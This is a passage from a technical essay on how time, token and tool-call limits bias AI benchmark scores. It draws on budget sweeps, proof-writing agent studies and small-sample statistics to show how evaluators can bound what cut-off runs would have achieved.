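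Even without a time limit, rerunning failed attempts can skew the recorded runs towards short ones, because a long run is more likely to lose its connection before it finishes. Suppose half of all runs need 10 minutes and half need 60, and the connection has a 2% chance of failing each minute. About 82% of the short runs will finish, but only 30% of the long ones. If the harness starts a new run after every failure, 73% of the completed runs it records will be short. The evaluator should therefore reconnect to the original run where the provider allows it, and otherwise keep the partial output of every failed attempt and report how many attempts failed.

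Stopping a whole study early can have a similar effect. Arjmandi's main experiment paused when it reached a spending limit. The four strongest configurations had success rates about five points higher at the pause than at the end, probably because many of the slow runs were still missing. Arjmandi adds that two snapshots can't prove this, and the weakest configuration's success rate rose after the pause.

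### Fresh runs that end before the old limit

Suppose that the evaluator takes ten tasks that were cut off at 30 minutes and reruns them without a limit. Six of the runs finish before minute 30, five of them correctly. Those five would have succeeded under the old limit too, so they show that the model can solve these tasks within 30 minutes and was unlucky the first time, not that the limit prevented five successes. The evaluator can correct for bad luck by giving every model several attempts at each task, but not by extending the limit.

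This will happen often. The evaluator chose these tasks because one run was unusually long, so the next run will tend to be shorter. Only the four runs that pass minute 30 test the critic's claim.

To get more runs that pass the 30-minute limit, the evaluator can start fresh runs of each task until one is still going at minute 30, then let that one continue to its end. This selects runs for being long, as the original limit did, and does so before anyone knows how they will end, unlike rerunning a task until a run finishes. The share of these runs that succeed by minute 40 estimates how likely a typical cut-off run was to succeed with ten more minutes. Finding out whether a particular run was in an unusually good position still requires resuming that run.

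Some tasks may rarely produce a second long run, so the plan should set a maximum number of tries, such as five, and the results should list the tasks where no try lasted past minute 30.

### What a probe costs

For tasks that need a single response, a probe is cheap. Suppose that 40% of fresh runs pass minute 30. To get ten that do, the evaluator needs about 25 runs. The ten long runs use up to 128,000 output tokens each, and the other 15 use up to 72,000 each, for a total of at most 2.36 million tokens. At the prices that Anthropic and OpenAI listed in late 2026, the most this could cost is:

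| Model | Price per million output tokens | One run of 128,000 tokens | Whole probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $2.56 | $47.20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $5.12 | $94.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $6.40 | $118.00 |

The prompts add little to the cost, since all 25, at 2,000 tokens each, would cost 50 cents with GPT-6 Astra. Fast mode, which Anthropic's *Claude Platform* page lists for both Claude models at twice the standard price, would double the figures for those two and change the number of tokens that fit into 30 minutes.

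Agents cost more because the model processes the whole history again at every turn. Suppose the history grows by 2,000 tokens a turn, half of them written by the model. GPT-6 Astra costs $1 per million tokens for cached input, $12.50 for adding new text to the cache and $50 for output. Over 100 turns, the agent rereads about 10 million tokens for $10, adds 200,000 to the cache for $2.50 and writes 100,000 for $5, for a total of $17.50.

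If removing the limit lets the agent continue for 200 turns, the amount it rereads roughly quadruples. OpenAI also doubles its input and cache prices once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, which this agent's would do at around turn 137. The 200-turn run would therefore cost more than $75. Cache prices make a large difference to that total. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists cached input at $0.20 per million tokens, a fifth of the price for GPT-6 Astra.

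Arjmandi's records show the same pattern. With Claude Opus 4.8 in one harness, runs of up to 20 minutes cost an average of $3.68 on the 12 tasks in the tool-output probe, and rereading cached text made up 65% of that configuration's total cost. An evaluator can't estimate the cost of a much longer run by scaling such a figure in proportion to time, so the rule for abandoning runs should include a spending limit for each run as well as a time limit.

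## What happened when evaluators raised or removed limits

Several teams have raised limits on tokens or tool calls, rather than on time. Sometimes accuracy rose by ten points or more, and sometimes the models used up the extra budget without reaching an answer. Applying these results to a time limit requires converting tokens or tool calls into wall-clock time.

### The UK AI Security Institute's budget sweep

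The broadest evidence comes from a budget sweep, an experiment that measures accuracy on a whole task set at many limits. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, describe one that they ran at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models. They gave six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, tasks from five benchmarks:

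- FrontierMath (advanced mathematics)
- Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects)
- Terminal-Bench (tasks on a computer's command line)
- SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software)
- HealthBench (medical conversations)

They also reused earlier results from two sets of hacking tasks.

Each model made ten runs at each task on the five main benchmarks. Each run had a limit of 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced older turns with a summary, so a full context window did not end the run.

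McFadyen and colleagues did every run at the largest budget, then re-scored those runs to get results for smaller budgets. This gives a success curve, which shows the average score at each budget. Each run keeps its best score so far, so the curve can never fall, even if the model later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

The researchers then compared their budgets with those in published evaluations. They had to estimate some of the published budgets, because 42 of the 61 sources they checked gave no token limit and 47 gave no time limit. Where a benchmark limited minutes or turns, they measured how many tokens their own runs had used by that limit.

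| Benchmark | Typical published budget (tokens) | Budget in the sweep | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | 0.1 |

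We calculated the last column by dividing each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew, because the budget increases are so unequal. Terminal-Bench gained little, but its budget rose by only 37%, while FrontierMath's rose tenfold. The two benchmarks' gains per tenfold increase are close. The Terminal-Bench figure assumes that accuracy would keep rising at the same rate well past 10 million tokens, which the sweep did not test.

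The measured gain also depends on the starting limit. Terminal-Bench sets a time limit for each task, ranging from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that these limits correspond to between about 1 million and 7.3 million tokens, and they measure the gain of 1.3 points from the top of that range. AISI's own summary of the research, *More compute, more capability*, starts from 1 million tokens and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks by 10 million. The sweep therefore gives little support for objecting to a three-hour limit on such tasks, but much more for objecting to a 15-minute limit.

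The two largest gains are also the least certain. The FrontierMath set had only 12 tasks, so a gain of 11.7 points is about 1.4 tasks, and the gains varied between models, with a reported spread of ±11 points. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is probably somewhat too high because the sweep applies the published limit of 64,000 tokens to reading and writing combined. The published limit covers only what a model writes, so runs reach the sweep's limit sooner.

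A token budget 625 times as large barely improved scores on HealthBench. All six models had stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. They may have lacked the medical knowledge to do better, or the language model that graded the answers may have been unable to recognise better ones.

### Whether accuracy was still rising at the cap

To see whether a curve had flattened by the end, McFadyen and colleagues calculated its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

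g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

In this formula, y is accuracy in percentage points, and g is how many points accuracy would gain from another tenfold increase in tokens if the rate stayed the same. If accuracy rises from 60% at 5 million tokens to 61.5% at 10 million, g is 1.5 / 0.301, or about 5. The researchers treat the curve as nearly flat when g is below 1.

By this measure, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens on Terminal-Bench, as were all ten models tested on a set of short hacking tasks at 50 million. On Humanity's Last Exam, when models got no feedback on their answers, scores for five of the six had leveled off by 5 million tokens. On FrontierMath, scores for the two oldest models leveled off early, while the later models generally continued to improve.

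But the threshold for calling a curve "still rising" is low. Each model made 430 runs on Terminal-Bench whether or not it received feedback, so two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to meet the threshold. On FrontierMath, each model made 60 runs, and a single late success gives a slope of 5.5. A "still rising" curve may therefore represent a large gain or a very small one.

Most unsuccessful runs in the sweep didn't reach the token cap. The harness stopped a run when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, and on four of the five benchmarks this ended more than 90% of the runs without feedback. On the fifth, Terminal-Bench, 34% of those runs reached the cap. The repeated-answer rule is also a limit, and it relies on another language model to judge whether two answers match. If that model wrongly judges that answers match, the harness can stop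 a run that was still making progress.

### Longer runs or more attempts

In the sweep, the extra budget allowed longer reasoning and more answers, up to 999 per run. In half of the runs, the harness returned a correct or incorrect verdict on each answer, or a partial score on HealthBench, and stopped at the first fully correct answer. In the other half, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. Each run in both halves received the score of its best answer.

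An ordinary evaluation accepts one answer, so lifting its limit would not produce all of these gains. On SWE-Bench Pro, counting the best answer instead of the first added 14.4 points, while raising the budget from 16 to 30 million tokens added 0.3. On Humanity's Last Exam, going above the typical budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. FrontierMath scores rose by almost the same amount either way (11.9 and 11.4 points), so feedback doesn't explain that improvement.

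McFadyen and colleagues also re-scored the runs that had no feedback, counting only the first answer or only the last. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, but the main results about budgets held. Rates fell most on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

An evaluator can also use extra compute to start new runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, with 5 million tokens per question, a single run found the correct answer to 42% of the questions, while at least one of ten 500,000-token runs found it for 61%. On FrontierMath, dividing the tokens among ten runs helped only once the total reached about 9 million, presumably because each run has to be long to succeed. On Humanity's Last Exam, then, a model that had not yet found the answer was more likely to find it by starting again than by continuing, though the ten answers are useful only if someone can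 tell which one is right.

The sweep also limited each model call to 90 minutes, and the researchers reran any run in which a call hit that limit. Such reruns can favour short runs, but the effect here is probably small. Each call allowed 16,000 tokens of reasoning, which takes less than seven minutes at 40 tokens a second, so a call that lasted 90 minutes had most likely stalled.

### Why fixed limits understate newer models more

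The sweep also found that a fixed limit tends to hide more of what newer models can do. To explain this, McFadyen and colleagues divided progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs to solve them.

Newer models had greater reach on all five main benchmarks and the short hacking tasks. They were more reliable on every one except HealthBench, but used significantly fewer tokens on only four. They began to solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens, and a limit stops those runs first. If newer models had only become quicker at the same tasks, a fixed limit would hide less of their ability with each generation.

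For 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any model had used to succeed. Tasks that would take a person twice as long needed about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, with a lot of variation around that trend.

Changing the token budget changes estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI measures a model's 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on hacking tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year of model releases, the upward trend in the horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. In another test, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

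A larger budget does not help every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving on the simulated attack well before the cap of 100 million tokens, apparently because it lacked the skill. Newer models gained less than older ones from splitting a budget across several short runs. Their advantage at large budgets came mostly from using one long run well, which a time limit on each run prevents.

### A proof at call 79

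*SaltBench* (Hickey, 2026) had agents write proofs for Verus, a program that checks whether Rust code meets its specification, with a cap of 40 tool calls per run. Claude Opus 5 solved nine of ten tasks, but four of those successes came between calls 35 and 40. With a cap of 34, it would have solved only five, so its success rate was still rising steeply at the cap of 40.

Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, attempted three of the tasks and reached the cap on all three without a proof. Hickey then ran Sonnet on one of them again with a cap of 120 calls:

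| Model | Cap | Calls used | Tokens | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 40 | 23 | 0.96 million | 5 minutes | Complete proof |
| Sonnet 5 | 40 | 40 | 3.05 million | 13 minutes | Nothing proved |
| Sonnet 5 | 120 | 79 | 8.38 million | 18 minutes | Complete proof |

The proof came from a fresh run, although one passage in the paper could give the impression that the stopped run continued and finished 39 calls later. The proof therefore doesn't show that the stopped run was on its way to one. It does show that Sonnet could solve the task and that a cap of 40 calls would have stopped a run that went on to succeed. A single success can't show how often that would happen, and Hickey did not rerun the other two tasks.

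The result also shows how little an evaluator may learn from the state of a run at the cap. Verus had counted no proved statements when the first Sonnet run stopped. Hickey explains that the count can stay at zero until the whole proof works, so an evaluator can't tell from a zero how much work remains.

Hickey planned to compare agents on 13 of these tasks using Sonnet and a cap of 40 calls, but cancelled the comparison because the results would partly have reflected the cap. With a cap of 120 calls, the comparison would have used at least 218 million tokens.

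### Caps that stopped most responses

The largest gains come from raising caps that were too short for a normal answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave the model Qwen3-8B 1,319 school-level mathematics problems under a series of token caps, with its separate reasoning mode off and everything else unchanged:

| Token cap | Correct | Stopped by the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1% | 100% |
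| 64 | 2.3% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.9% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.2% | 0.2% |

Almost all of the gain came between 128 and 512 tokens, about the length this model needs to write out a solution. At 256 tokens, 51.6% of responses were correct but only 40.8% had finished, so at least one response in ten already contained the correct answer when the cap stopped it.

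The last doubling, from 512 to 1,024 tokens, produced a much smaller gain. About 37 more responses finished, but the number of correct answers rose by only about 15. Some of the 37 may already have counted as correct at 512 tokens, but even in this very favourable case, the slowest responses seem to have succeeded less often than the rest.

The same cap can restrict a model far more in one mode than in another. When Verma turned on Qwen's reasoning mode with a cap of 256 tokens, the model used all of them on reasoning, the cap cut off every response, and accuracy was 8.4%.

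Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, found a similar problem in their own evaluation and fixed most of it. One test in their system, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, measures whether a model keeps to a correct answer when a user argues against it. The original token cap cut off 95.7% of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's responses. Raising the cap to 24,287 tokens reduced that share to 8.1%. For Falcon-H1R-7B, another reasoning model, the share fell from 81% to 1.9%.

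The check compares the pass rates of stopped and finished responses under each cap, rather than directly comparing accuracy before and after the cap changed. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, stopped responses passed 31 percentage points less often than finished ones under the old cap and 28 points less often under the new one. The gap hardly changed, but the share of responses that were stopped fell from 95.7% to 8.1%. If stopped responses had passed as often as finished ones, the model's pass rate would have been about 30 points higher under the old cap (0.957 × 31) and about 2 points higher under the new one (0.081 × 28).

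The effect of the cap could be larger than this product, which the researchers treat as an upper bound, because the stopped responses could have passed more often than the finished ones. The estimate of 30 points could also be much too high, because only 4.3% of responses finished under the old cap, and those may well have been for the easiest problems.

On a different test, which measured whether models follow detailed instructions, the limit still cut off 48.5% of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's responses after the change. The pass rate for those responses was 45 percentage points lower than for the rest, so the limit may have lowered the model's score.

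A higher token cap would not have fixed every cut-off response. Qwen3-30B-A3B reached the cap in 22.9% of its responses to harmful requests. Wang, Yu and Zhang attributed this to a fault in the model, which got stuck adding accent marks to letters. It would probably have kept adding them under a higher cap.

### Four times the tokens for a counting task

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested a task on which extra tokens made little difference. They gave 205 models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated and separated by commas, and asked how many there were. The median counting capacity, meaning the length up to which a model usually gives the exact number, was 50 items.

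Dai and Fan compared the capacity of 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median difference was zero, although the typical model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. But 16 models had reached their cap of 8,192 tokens before they began to give wrong answers. The cap may have hidden gains from reasoning, so Dai and Fan repeated those 16 tests with a cap four times as high.

Capacity rose for 13 models and fell for three, with a median gain of about 12 items. These five show the range:

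| Model | Capacity with 8,192 tokens | Capacity with 32,768 tokens | How the second test ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | at least 28 | at least 84 | Ran out of tokens |
| Kimi K2.6 | at least 56 | 93 | Wrong answers |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | at least 72 | at least 76 | Ran out of tokens |
| Gemma 4 26B | at least 41 | at least 40 | Ran out of tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | at least 45 | 37 | Wrong answers |

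The small changes may be due to chance, since repeating the same test can give a noticeably different capacity. Across all 77 models, the median difference between reasoning on and off rose from zero to one item with the larger cap.

Dai and Fan write that the models ran out of tokens at nearly the same counts as before. Some did, but the capacity of DeepSeek V3.1 tripled. Ten of the 16 repeat tests ended before the model clearly began to fail, eight because it ran out of tokens again and two because the test ended. An even larger cap might raise those ten results further. The results count against the critic's claim that the models were close to succeeding, but the weaker claim that they would succeed eventually remains open for most of them.

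The saved reasoning helps explain why models failed despite using so many tokens. Writing out 100 items takes at most about 400 tokens, yet some models used all 32,768 on lists of that length or shorter. Dai and Fan read 697 reasoning records from failed attempts. In 140, the model recounted the list repeatedly until it ran out of tokens, sometimes abandoning a correct total along the way.

A model that is counting identical items and notes "57 so far" has no way to find the 57th item again. Longer reasoning helps more when each step has a label. Claude Sonnet 5 loses count at 89 identical items but can follow a chain of about 300 links in which each word points to another.

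Sometimes evaluators can't change the relevant setting. In *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026), models had to guess the date of monthly economic data with the dates removed. One provider doesn't let users change its model's reasoning mode, and in that mode the model rarely settled on an answer. Jia got fewer than ten usable answers for the months before the model's knowledge cutoff and fewer than ten for the months after, and reported the result as undefined instead of counting the missing answers as failures.

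### What separates the cases

The clearest difference between these cases is how the limit compares with the length of a successful run. A cap of 256 tokens is about as long as a typical solution to a school mathematics problem, so doubling it added 40 points. The published budget for SWE-Bench Pro is more than almost any successful run in the sweep used, so nearly doubling it added only 0.3 points. Evaluators can often see this in their existing data. In SaltBench, Opus 5's successes were bunched just below the cap, which suggested that other runs needed a slightly higher one.

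The cap-hit rate alone is a poor guide to whether a cut-off model was about to succeed. Phi-4-reasoning-plus and the models that counted letters both ran out of tokens often. Phi-4-reasoning-plus mostly needed more tokens to finish an answer, while many of the counting models were going over the same list again.

The type of task also matters, though its effect is hard to separate from that of budget size. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. This fits the hacking tasks and the Verus proofs, where the agent could submit each attempt to a checker. It fits SWE-Bench Pro less well. Agents there could run code but still gained little, probably because the published budget was already generous. It also doesn't fit Humanity's Last Exam, where models gained about eight points without tools or feedback.

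The same limit can lower a stronger model's score by more or less than a weaker model's, depending on the task. On the Verus task that both models solved, Sonnet 5 used almost nine times as many tokens as Opus 5, so a limit would stop the weaker model first. On very long tasks, the weaker model may fail with any budget, so a limit can lower only the stronger model's score. A fixed limit can therefore exaggerate the gap between two models on moderately hard tasks and hide it on the hardest ones.

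A limit can also affect two groups of runs unequally when both use the same model. In another part of SaltBench, Hickey told some agents to write a specification and prove their code against it, and left others to work as they liked. Among the Sonnet 5 runs that built new components without a supplied specification, the budget stopped 5 of 15 in the proving group and none in the other group. Comparing only the finished runs would favour the proving group. Hickey therefore checked whether each comparison would still hold if the unfinished runs had all failed or all succeeded.

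None of these limits translates directly into minutes. The stopped Sonnet run reached its limit of 40 calls after 13 minutes, and the run that produced the proof took 18 minutes. A 15-minute cap would have stopped only the successful run, and a 30-minute cap would have stopped neither.

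## What a handful of uncapped runs can and cannot show

Sonnet 5's proof at call 79 shows that the model can do that task, however many earlier runs failed. But its success rate with 120 calls could still be anywhere from 5% to nearly 100%.

A single uncapped run that passes minute 40 without a correct answer refutes the claim that every run still going at minute 30 would have succeeded by minute 40. It doesn't show that most of the other runs would have failed too.

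Most disputes about time limits depend on a success rate, which neither result gives. A few runs can't estimate that rate precisely, but they can rule out some values, which is sometimes enough to settle the dispute.

### Showing that a model can do a task

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a completed task as conclusive evidence of a capability and as a lower bound on what the model can do. It adds that a capability shown in one setting may not carry over to another. For example, Sonnet had a program that checked its proofs and might have done worse without it.

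A success is weaker evidence when the grading is more likely to produce a false positive. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) quantifies this for safety tests, where a "success" is a harmful output. If a procedure produces a false positive with probability ε, one positive result multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 1/ε. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, so one correct answer multiplies the odds by only four. For a proof that a proof checker accepts, ε is tiny, so one success is close to conclusive.

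Selective reporting doesn't undermine a claim that a model can do a task. If a critic chooses the most promising task, runs it fifty times and reports only the run that worked, the model has still done the task, but nobody can infer its success rate from that run.

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) make the same point about AI mathematics in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*. Famous results, such as the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, show what AI systems can do but not how often they do it. To measure a rate, they drew 200 conjectures at random from recent papers and gave them to GPT models in up to three passes. The models proposed a proof or counterexample for 125 conjectures, and 84% of these (about 105, or just over half of the original 200) passed a review by another copy of the same model. Some of the counterexamples exploited loose wording. One refuted a conjecture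 with the trivial group, a case its authors had probably meant to exclude, so the rate also depends on what the evaluator counts as a success.

### No successes in n runs

If uncapped runs are independent and each has probability p of giving a correct answer, the chance that n runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds half the time would fail all of three runs 12.5% of the time, so three failures don't rule out a success rate of 50%.

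The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Any higher rate would produce n failures in a row less than 5% of the time. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect.

| Runs, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate | "Rule of three" (3/n) |
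|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

The last column shows 3/n, a shortcut that many medical researchers use. Taking logarithms of the equation above gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. With few runs, p isn't small and the shortcut fails, giving 100% for three runs and an impossible 150% for two. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends it only for samples of more than 30. Its errors are always on the cautious side, but the exact formula takes one line on a calculator, so there's no reason to use the shortcut for a small probe.

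In the Leipzig mathematics tests, Stump and colleagues marked an answer incorrect after three attempts ended in an error or a timeout. A model with a 60% chance of finishing correctly on each attempt would fail all three on about 6% of questions.

In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) gave DeepSeek models mathematics problems with a cap of 8,192 tokens. In 300 question-model pairs, the cap never stopped a response before it reached a final answer. If the pairs are independent, the true rate of such stops is probably below 1%, so the objection that the cap cut off a model about to succeed would apply to very few responses.

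The usual error bar is useless here because it has zero width when the observed success rate is zero. The formula is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show this problem on a real benchmark of 20 questions, where the formula implies complete certainty about a model's score. They recommend either the Wilson interval, a standard correction for small samples, or a Bayesian calculation that starts by assuming all success rates are equally likely. After ten failures, the Bayesian upper bound is 24%, close to the 26% in the table.

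The 24% and 26% bounds mean slightly different things. The Bayesian calculation gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 24%, if its starting assumption is right. The 26% comes from a procedure that gives a correct bound at least 95% of the time across many evaluators, so that 95% applies to the procedure rather than to any one probe.

### Planning the number of runs

Carter and Woolson also turn the formula round to plan a study. To rule out a rate of p or more at the 95% level, the evaluator needs n straight failures, where

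n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

One example is a drug meant to prevent the hearing loss that the cancer treatment cisplatin causes in up to 31% of cases. If seven patients take the drug and none loses hearing, that is enough to rule out a rate that high at the less strict confidence level of 90%.

The critic of the invented evaluation claims that at least one in five of the long runs will succeed by minute 40. For p = 0.2, the formula gives 13.4, so the evaluator needs 14 fresh runs. Ten would be too few, because even if all ten failed, a success rate of one in five would still be plausible.

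Fewer runs are needed to test the claim that many of the cut-off runs were about to succeed than the claim that a few were. Kaur measures the strength of a result by how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than under another. For n straight failures, this ratio is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ, where q₁ and q₀ are the success rates under the first and second hypotheses. Suppose the critic thinks that half of the cut-off runs were about to succeed, and the evaluator thinks one in twenty were. Three straight failures favour the evaluator by about 7 to 1, and ten by about 600 to 1. If the critic claims only one in ten, ten straight failures favour the evaluator by less than 2 to 1.

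### One success in ten

If one of ten runs succeeds, the true success rate could be 10%, but a wide range of other rates could easily have produced the same result.

The lower limit is the success rate p at which ten runs would produce one or more successes only 5% of the time. Solving 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives p of about 0.5%. The upper limit is the rate at which ten runs would produce one success or none only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ = 0.05 gives p of about 39%.

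The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 0.5% to 39%. Each limit is set separately at the 95% level, so together they form a 90% interval, because the rate can lie outside on either side. The 95% interval by the same method, Clopper-Pearson, runs from 0.25% to 44.5%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method as guaranteed to reach its stated level but conservative, so its intervals tend to be wider than necessary. The 95% Wilson interval is narrower, at 1.8% to 40%.

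At 0.5%, the limit prevented almost no successes, and at 39%, it prevented about 12 among the 30 cut-off tasks. Ten runs can't easily distinguish those two possibilities, whatever method is used. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents software for small AI evaluations that reports no statistics below 15 items. That default is sensible for comparing models but too strict for a probe, where an exact bound from ten runs, or even three, is valid as long as readers see how wide it is.

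### Bounding the score

In the invented evaluation, the model solved 40 of 200 tasks and the time limit stopped 30 runs. Without the limit, the score would have been between 20% (40/200), if all 30 had failed, and 35% (70/200), if all 30 had succeeded. Calculating this range requires no probe and no assumptions about the cut-off runs.

If the model's rival scored 40%, the dispute is settled, because the model would still be behind even if the critic were right about every cut-off run. The rival may have cut-off runs of its own, but those could only raise its score.

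The range is much less useful when the limit stops a large share of the runs. *Codoku* (2026), a set of puzzles that test how well coding agents reason about programs, reports 1,500 runs. Agents succeeded in 624 of them, and the time limit stopped 694. The reported success rate is 42%, but it could have been as high as 88% without the time limit.

Accuracy among finished runs is a poor guide to where the true figure lies in such a range. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of human-written puzzles, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 each timed out on 20 of 255 puzzles. When the researchers reran the models and recovered some of the missing answers, Kimi's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 62.9% and Grok's from 55.0% to 50.6%, because the models had timed out on the puzzles that were hardest for them.

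In *Codoku*, the run records also suggest that the true figure is well below 88%. Every successful run tested at least one candidate solution, with a median of five tests, while only 17% of unsuccessful runs tested any. But some agents may have needed a long time before their first test, so a probe would be better evidence.

### What ten resumed runs add

Suppose the evaluator draws ten of the 30 cut-off runs at random, resumes them without the limit, and none succeeds. How many of the 30 could still be successes?

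The earlier formula isn't quite right here, because the evaluator has checked a third of a small, fixed group. That formula comes from the binomial distribution, which ASTM (2009), an industrial standard for samples in which inspectors find no defects, uses for items from a continuing process. For items from a finite lot, the standard uses the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for the items already checked.

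If six of the 30 runs are successes, all six must be among the 20 that the evaluator didn't draw. The chance of that is

20/30 × 19/29 × 18/28 × 17/27 × 16/26 × 15/25 = 6.5%.

Seven successes would add another factor, 14/24, to the calculation and lower the chance to 3.8%. At the 95% level, the largest plausible number of successes is therefore six, so the score without the limit would be at most 46/200, or 23%.

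| Cut-off runs resumed, all failures | Most successes still plausible among the 30 | Highest plausible score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 30 | 35% |
| 3 | 18 | 29% |
| 5 | 12 | 26% |
| 10 | 6 | 23% |
| 15 | 3 | 21.5% |
| 20 | 2 | 21% |
| 30 | 0 | 20% |

The first few uncapped runs narrow the range of plausible scores the most. If a model's score could be anywhere from 20% to 35%, we can't tell whether it beats a rival at 30%. But if three uncapped runs all fail, the highest plausible score drops to 29%, just below the rival's.

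A rival that scored 22% solved 44 tasks. After ten failures, the model could still plausibly have solved 46, so the evaluator can't say which is better. Ruling out the model overtaking this rival would take 13 straight failures, compared with 11 for the rival in earlier sections, which solved 45.

If one of the ten resumed runs succeeds, the same reasoning gives a range of one to ten successes among the 30, and a score between 20.5% and 25%. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) gives an efficient way to calculate exact intervals for such cases, with free software.

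### The assumption of a fixed outcome

The count of six assumes that each cut-off run has a fixed outcome, which the evaluator reveals by resuming it. But sampling is random, so a run that fails when resumed once might succeed if the evaluator resumed it again.

The bound still holds for one continuation of each run, but it limits the average over many continuations less tightly. If every one of the 30 runs had a 25% chance of success, ten continuations would all fail 5.6% of the time, so that possibility remains plausible. For the average, the evaluator should use the earlier formula, which gives an upper limit of 26% on the success rate. At that rate, an average of 7.8 of the 30 runs would succeed and the score would be just under 24%, less than a percentage point above the score under the first bound.

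An evaluator who uses fresh runs has to make a further assumption, because a fresh run replaces the cut-off run instead of completing it. Ten fresh runs that pass minute 30 and then fail give an upper bound on how often such runs succeed. To apply that bound to the original 30 cut-off runs, the evaluator has to assume that they were typical long runs, not unusually promising ones.

### Luck in the choice of tasks

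These bounds describe one run at each of 200 particular tasks. Generalising to other tasks of the same kind adds uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The 95% Wilson interval around 20% runs from 15% to 26%, and the one around 35% runs from 29% to 42%. Allowing for both the cut-off runs and the choice of tasks, accuracy on such tasks in general could be from 15% to 42%. This range includes the rival's 40%, although the rival clearly did better on these 200 tasks.

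*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) shows that the choice of sample can create more uncertainty than missing results. Models predicted the answers of 430 people, but some predictions were missing or invalid. The researchers gave each of these the best and then the worst possible score, and the direction of 256 of 270 comparisons stayed the same. When they repeated the calculation on 500 random resamples of the people, to account for chance in who took part, only 102 comparisons still had a clear direction.

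### Hand-picked tasks and repeated runs

The bounds assume independent runs on tasks drawn at random, and a small probe can easily break both conditions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) describes a probe that broke both. Before an experiment on 198 science questions, Bahuguna tested a cap of 6,144 tokens with 32 responses, four to each of the eight questions with the lowest ID numbers. The cap stopped none of them. Treating these as 32 independent runs gives an upper bound of 8.9% on the cap-hit rate, but in the full experiment the cap stopped 29% of 1,253 responses.

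The probe was accurate for the eight questions it used. When the full experiment repeated them, the cap stopped only 3% of responses. But on the other questions the experiment reached, the cap stopped 32%, and responses were 1.7 times as long on average. The probe had used the questions with the lowest ID numbers, which happened to need less text. Bahuguna now draws probe questions at random and records the seed.

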